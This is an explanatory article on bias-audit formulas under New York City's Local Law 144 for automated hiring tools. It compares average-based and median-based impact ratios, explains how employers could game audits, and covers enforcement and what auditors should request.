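New York City had to choose between an invariant measure and a scale-dependent one when it wrote its rules for auditing hiring software. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the law as the first of its kind in the country. For tools that give each candidate a score, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed one formula in September 2022 and replaced it three months later.

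### From average scores to the median

Both formulas produce an "impact ratio", which compares each group with the group that does best. The first version, in the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), divided "the average score of all individuals in a category" by the average score of the highest-scoring category. In its example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". White men average 86 and Hispanic women average 47, so the ratio for Hispanic women is 0.547.

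Readers usually compare such ratios with 0.8, a benchmark called the four-fifths rule, which comes from federal guidelines on employee selection. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain that federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, though the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. In the draft's example, six of the fourteen combinations of sex and race fall below 0.8.

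The four-fifths rule is about selection rates, which don't depend on a scale. Average scores do. On the scale s^k, the invented groups average 1/(k + 1) and 2/((k + 1)(k + 2)), so the ratio of b's average to a's is

2/(k + 2).

The fairness measure is 0.67 on the original scale and exactly 0.80 after taking the square root of each score. A vendor could therefore meet the benchmark by reporting √s instead of s, without changing any candidate's rank.

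| Scale | Average, a | Average, b | Ratio of averages | Ratio of shares above the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s³ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.618 |
| s | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.618 |
| √s | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.618 |
| s + 1 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.618 |
| Credit points | 583 | 540 | 0.93 | 0.618 |

Even adding a constant to every score changes the ratio of averages, but not the difference between them. In the city's example, adding 109 points to everyone's culture-fit score would raise the ratios for all fourteen groups to at least 0.80. On the log-odds scale, the ratio is undefined because group a averages 0.

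The last column of the table follows the revised formula. This formula first appeared in the second draft, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Statement of Basis and Purpose of Proposed Rule*, and remained in the department's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). A group's "scoring rate" is how often "individuals in a category receive a score above the sample's median score". The impact ratio divides this rate by that of the highest-scoring group. The department lists the new calculation among the changes that followed public comments, but doesn't say what was wrong with averages.

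About 61.8 percent of group a and 38.2 percent of group b score above their pooled median of 0.382, which gives the ratio of 0.618. A strictly increasing transform moves the median along with the people on either side of it. (With an even number of people, the median is usually the midpoint of the two middle scores. The midpoint can shift relative to those scores, but it stays between them, so the same people are above it.)

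The revised formula treats high scores as good. If a tool reports the risk that a candidate will quit, however, a score above the median counts against the candidate. Applied unchanged to the invented groups on such a reversed scale, the formula gives group b a ratio of 1.00 and group a a ratio of 0.618, so a reader would identify the wrong group as disadvantaged.

### Stretching the scale where the groups agree

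A change of scale can easily change the ratio of averages because, on a scale that starts at 0, this ratio is a weighted average of impact ratios. The impact ratio at each cut-off is b's positive rate divided by a's, and it is weighted by the length of scale around that cut-off and by a's positive rate there. In the invented example, the impact ratio at cut-off s is (1 − s)²/(1 − s), or 1 − s. It is close to 1 at the bottom of the scale, where nearly everybody passes, and close to 0 at the top.

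A firm can therefore raise its ratio just by lengthening the bottom of the scale, as the square root does. Adding a constant is a cruder way to do this, since it extends the scale below the lowest score, where 100 percent of both groups pass.

Area gaps and mean gaps can be manipulated in the same way, because a change of scale reweights the CDF gaps at individual cut-offs. A firm can shrink either gap by stretching the parts of the scale where the two CDFs are close and compressing the parts where they are far apart. Suppose a vendor converts the invented scores to a "fit score" from 0 to 100, giving the bottom and top quarters of the old scale 45 points each and the middle half 10. Simply multiplying the old scores by 100 would give an area gap of 16.7 points, but this conversion gives 11.7, a reduction of 30 percent. Nothing about the conversion looks suspicious, and the vendor might defend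 it as a way to help recruiters tell the best candidates apart.

A conversion can also improve one of the two scale-dependent measures while worsening the other. Converting to the scale s⁹, which stretches the top, halves the area gap from 0.167 to 0.082, but it also lowers the ratio of averages from 0.67 to 0.18, further from the value of 1 that indicates equal averages. A firm free to choose both the scale and the measure therefore has considerable room to make its scores look fairer.

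An auditor with both the old and new scores can detect a change of scale by computing a scale-invariant measure as well as the area gap. If the area gap has shrunk but the whole P–P curve is the same, the firm has only changed the scale. Without the old scores, the auditor can report the rank-weighted gap instead of the area gap.

### The price of using one cut-off

The median rule is invariant because it uses only a single point in the ranking. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this is too little, and give invented examples of differences the rule misses. In one, both groups' scores follow normal distributions centred on 50, but one distribution is narrower. The medians are equal, so the city's ratio is 1.00 however much the spreads differ. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, for instance, a cut-off of 60 would accept about 5 percent of the narrow group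 and 24 percent of the wide one. A cut-off of 40 would favour the narrow group, accepting about 95 percent of it and 76 percent of the wide one.

They then used data on real candidates from a recruitment company. The data contained scores from 0 to 100 for 77,460 people, produced by ten models, along with each person's gender and ethnicity. The company accepted people using a cut-off score of 50. For each of the 20 pairings of model and attribute, Filippi and colleagues checked whether the median rule and the company's cut-off agreed about which groups fell below 0.8.

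The selection-rate ratios at the median and at the real cut-off led to different conclusions in four settings, all of them comparisons by ethnicity. In the clearest case, the company selected candidates of two or more ethnicities at 0.75 times the highest group's rate, but their ratio at the median was 0.85. An audit that followed the city's formula, which uses the median, would have raised no concern about this group.

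The other cases are less clear. One group had a ratio of 0.800 at the median and 0.79 at the real cut-off, which counts as a disagreement only because the 0.8 threshold lies between them. In another case the median rule was stricter, giving Asian candidates a ratio of 0.799, compared with 0.91 at the real cut-off. The two rules agreed in 16 of the 20 settings. The results come from one company whose cut-off was in the middle of its scale, where Filippi and colleagues had expected little disagreement. An employer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would have a cut-off much further from the median.

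The abandoned formula, the ratio of averages, did worse. It was above 0.8 for every ethnic group in all four settings. Under one of the ten models, Black candidates had a ratio of 0.72 at the median and 0.70 at the real cut-off, but their ratio of averages was 0.84.

### Measures over every selection share

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements that use the whole ranking. Both start from the impact ratio r(q) that a group would have if the employer selected the top share q of all candidates. For group b in the invented example:

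| Share of everyone selected | Selected from a | Selected from b | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.1% | 2.9% | 0.17 |
| 25% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 61.8% | 38.2% | 0.62 |
| 72% | 80.0% | 64.0% | 0.80 |
| 90% | 93.2% | 86.8% | 0.93 |

The first measure, AucDI, is the average of these ratios over all selection shares:

AucDI = ∫ r(q) w(q) dq,

where w(q) expresses how likely the employer is to select that share. With no information about the employer, w is 1 everywhere. The second measure, PfDI, is the probability that a selection share drawn from w gives a ratio of at least 0.8. For group b, with w equal to 1, AucDI is 0.58. The ratio reaches 0.8 only when the employer selects at least 72 percent of candidates, so PfDI is 0.28.

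Both measures stay the same when the scale changes. If no one is tied at the cut-off, selecting the top share q picks the same people on every scale, so r(q) doesn't change for any q. The weights w don't change either, because they are assigned to shares of people, not to scores.

For each of the four settings where the median rule and the real cut-off disagreed, the table shows which group was responsible, as a check on how well these measures would have done.

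| Model | Group | Average-based ratio | Median rule | Real cut-off | AucDI | PfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Two or more | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Two or more | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Filippi and colleagues use 0.8 as the benchmark for both measures, though they acknowledge that other thresholds are possible. At that benchmark, AucDI agrees with the result at the real cut-off for models 1 and 2 but misses the shortfall in models 3 and 5. PfDI flags all four groups, including the Asian candidates whose ratio at the real cut-off was 0.91, well above the benchmark. It also flags white candidates under model 2 and Black candidates under model 5, whose ratios at the real cut-off were 0.97 and 0.83.

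A small change in the ratio can change PfDI sharply because PfDI depends on a threshold. A group with a ratio of 0.81 at nearly every selection share would score close to 1, and a group with 0.79 would score close to 0. AucDI's weakness is that it gives substantial weight to selection shares near 100 percent, where any tool looks fair. In the invented example, the equally weighted average of 0.58 would badly understate the problem for an employer that selects one candidate in ten. If the auditor knows that an employer selects between 20 and 40 percent of candidates and sets w to match that range, AucDI falls to 0.42.

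Filippi and colleagues say that if a specific cut-off is in use, it is better to treat the tool as a yes-or-no classifier and measure the ratio at that cut-off. Their proposals are for cases in which nobody knows the cut-off or there isn't one. They recommend reporting several measures side by side. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that also performs audits under the law.

### Passing an invariant audit anyway

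An invariant measure rules out only one way of improving the numbers without improving the model. Employers' published audits show signs of some of the others.

**Group-specific maps.** The firm could convert each candidate's score to a percentile among people of the same sex or race before giving the scores to the auditor. The groups would then have the same score distribution and an impact ratio of 1.00 at every cut-off. If recruiters see the original scores, the audit results don't apply to the scores they use.

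When scores are coarsely rounded, whether a tool meets the benchmark can depend on whether the auditor counts people above the median or those at or above it. Suppose a tool reports the invented scores as one to five stars, with each star covering a fifth of the scale. The median candidate has two stars. In group a, 60 percent score above the median, with three stars or more, compared with 36 percent in group b, so the ratio is 0.60 and the tool misses the benchmark. If the auditor counts people at or above the median, as Filippi and colleagues do in their formula, the shares are 80 and 64 percent, so the ratio is 0.80 and the tool meets it. On unrounded scores, this choice hardly matters. If more than half of all candidates get the top rating, no one scores above the median and the city's ratio is undefined.

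The median depends on who is in the sample, so whoever assembles the sample can shift it to get a more favourable ratio. In the invented example, the ratio is 0.52 if group a makes up 90 percent of the sample and 0.69 if group b does. The firm could raise the ratio further by adding applicants for other jobs, drawn equally from both groups, who all score below 0.2. Once these applicants make up 31 percent of the sample, the median drops to 0.2 and the ratio rises to 0.80.

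The final rule allows this. It lets auditors pool data from several employers, and Gerchick and colleagues point out that the pool can mix different jobs. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) complain that the law does not limit where or when the data were collected. They suspect that the candidates in some published audits were not from New York, based on the population breakdowns. They recommend using only data from the last twelve months and from hiring relevant to the city.

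When an employer has too little data of its own, the rule also allows "test data", meaning anything other than records of the tool in use. Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, contained in 44 reports. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. One set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group. In another case, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python, and no choice of measure can make an audit of made-up scores informative about the tool.

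Employers must publish a summary that includes the number of applicants, the scoring rates and the impact ratios, but the rule does not require them to report the cut-off they apply. Gerchick and colleagues call the sample median "unrealistic" because employers set their own thresholds, and they ask for measures of disparity at all points in the distribution of scores. An employer using the invented scores with a cut-off of 0.8 would select group b at one fifth of group a's rate, but its published impact ratio would still be 0.62.

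Missing data and small groups add uncertainty that has nothing to do with manipulation. In 83 percent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, race or sex was missing for some applicants. They calculated how far this could move each ratio by supposing that everyone with missing data belonged to the group in question. If x people are missing, the group's true rate must then lie between

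selected/(applicants + x) and (selected + x)/(applicants + x).

In the final rule's own example, 34 of 76 women and 50 of 92 men score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. Another 15 people are of unknown sex or race. If all 15 were women, the ratio could be anything from 0.69 to 0.99, depending on how many of them scored above the median. Across the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues admit is extreme. When they spread the missing people across groups in proportion to the known applicants, the figure fell to 28 percent.

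Chance also matters, because the benchmark does not account for sample size. If two groups of 50 people have scores drawn from the same distribution, one group's share above the median will be less than 0.8 times the other's about 32 percent of the time. With 500 people in each group, this almost never happens. The city's example includes categories of only four people, and one such category ties for the highest scoring rate, at three out of four. If the fourth person had also scored above the median, the ratio for a group with a rate of 50 percent would have fallen from 0.67 to 0.50. The rule lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but four people out of 168 is 2.4 percent.

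### Enforcement up to late 2026

Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023 but had little force in its first two years. Gerchick and colleagues, writing in 2025, knew of no enforcement action under it. They found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies, though employers have wide latitude to decide that the law doesn't cover their tools. Of the audits they found, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8, but the law didn't require anyone to act on a low ratio. Discrimination claims fall under other laws and, in the city, are handled by a different agency.

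In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the department had enforced the law up to June of that year. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes it. The Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, which include interviewing companies and watching demonstrations of their tools. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

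The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement. It lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises firms to inventory their automated hiring tools. More capacity for analysis would help with the problems above, since finding a padded sample or a normed score takes someone who can work with the data.

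Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and prohibited them from using it to discriminate (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect city employees but does not regulate the scoring formula. At the federal level, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection, the legal idea behind the four-fifths rule. This protection covers practices that create unfair barriers for a group.

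### What an auditor should request

Whatever the score is for, an auditor should ask for individual records that include the model's raw output, the score users saw, and each person's group. Group averages are not enough, because the auditor can't compute a P–P curve from them. As a quick check on the conversion from raw output to reported score, the auditor can sort everyone by raw output. If the firm applied a single non-decreasing function, the reported score never falls as the raw output rises, and people with the same raw output have the same reported score whatever their group. Van Woerkom and colleagues found misplaced COMPAS deciles in much this way. If plotting reported scores against raw outputs gives a separate curve for each group, the firm has used a different conversion for each group, and the auditor should measure gaps in the scores users saw.

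The auditor also needs to know which employers, jobs and dates the scores cover, how many people have no recorded race or sex, and whether any of the scores are test data. A ratio for several jobs combined can differ from the ratio for every one of those jobs, so the audit should give separate results for each job that has enough people.

What to report after that depends on how people use the score.

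**If the score ranks people,** as when a recruiter works down a sorted list, the natural report is a table of selection shares like the one above, with the number of people behind each figure. The shares are the same on every scale, and readers can look up the one that applies to them. The rank-weighted gap and the AUC between groups can summarize the table. The auditor should ask how far down the list recruiters usually read, because a candidate in hundredth place may have almost no chance of a call. Filippi and colleagues mention ranking measures that give less weight to lower positions for this reason. These measures don't change with the scale as long as the weights depend only on position. The auditor should also ask how the software orders people with equal scores.

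**If the score decides who passes a cut-off,** the auditor needs every cut-off in force during the audit period, with its dates and scale. The main result is each group's positive rate at the actual cut-off, from which readers can calculate the difference or the ratio. The firm may change its cut-off soon after the audit, so the report should also cover the range of cut-offs it might plausibly use. When a vendor sells one tool to many employers, each employer needs the figures at its own cut-off, not a single pooled ratio at the median. After any change of scale, the auditor should check whether the firm converted its cut-off or kept the old number.

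**If the score sets a price,** a loan size or some other amount, an invariant measure is not enough, and the auditor should ask for the price formula and the amounts that people paid. Many firms charge by tiers, in which case each boundary between tiers works as a cut-off and the price difference there is its weight. Suppose a lender charges $600 to borrowers scoring up to 0.2, $400 to those between 0.2 and 0.5, and $300 to everyone above. The CDF gaps at the two boundaries are 0.16 and 0.25, so group b pays

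200 × 0.16 + 100 × 0.25 = $57

more on average. The sum also shows where the extra cost arises: $32 of it comes from the lower boundary, although the CDF gap is larger at the upper one.

An auditor who does not know how the tool will be used, perhaps because the vendor has not yet sold it, can still publish the selection-share table. A gap in average scores is worth adding only if the scale has a meaning of its own, such as calibrated probability. The report should then name the scale and give evidence of the calibration.

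All of this relies on records that the audited firm supplies. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells audits, suggest that regulators work with the developers and auditors to rerun a small random sample of audited systems. This would check that the data in each audit came from the system in use.
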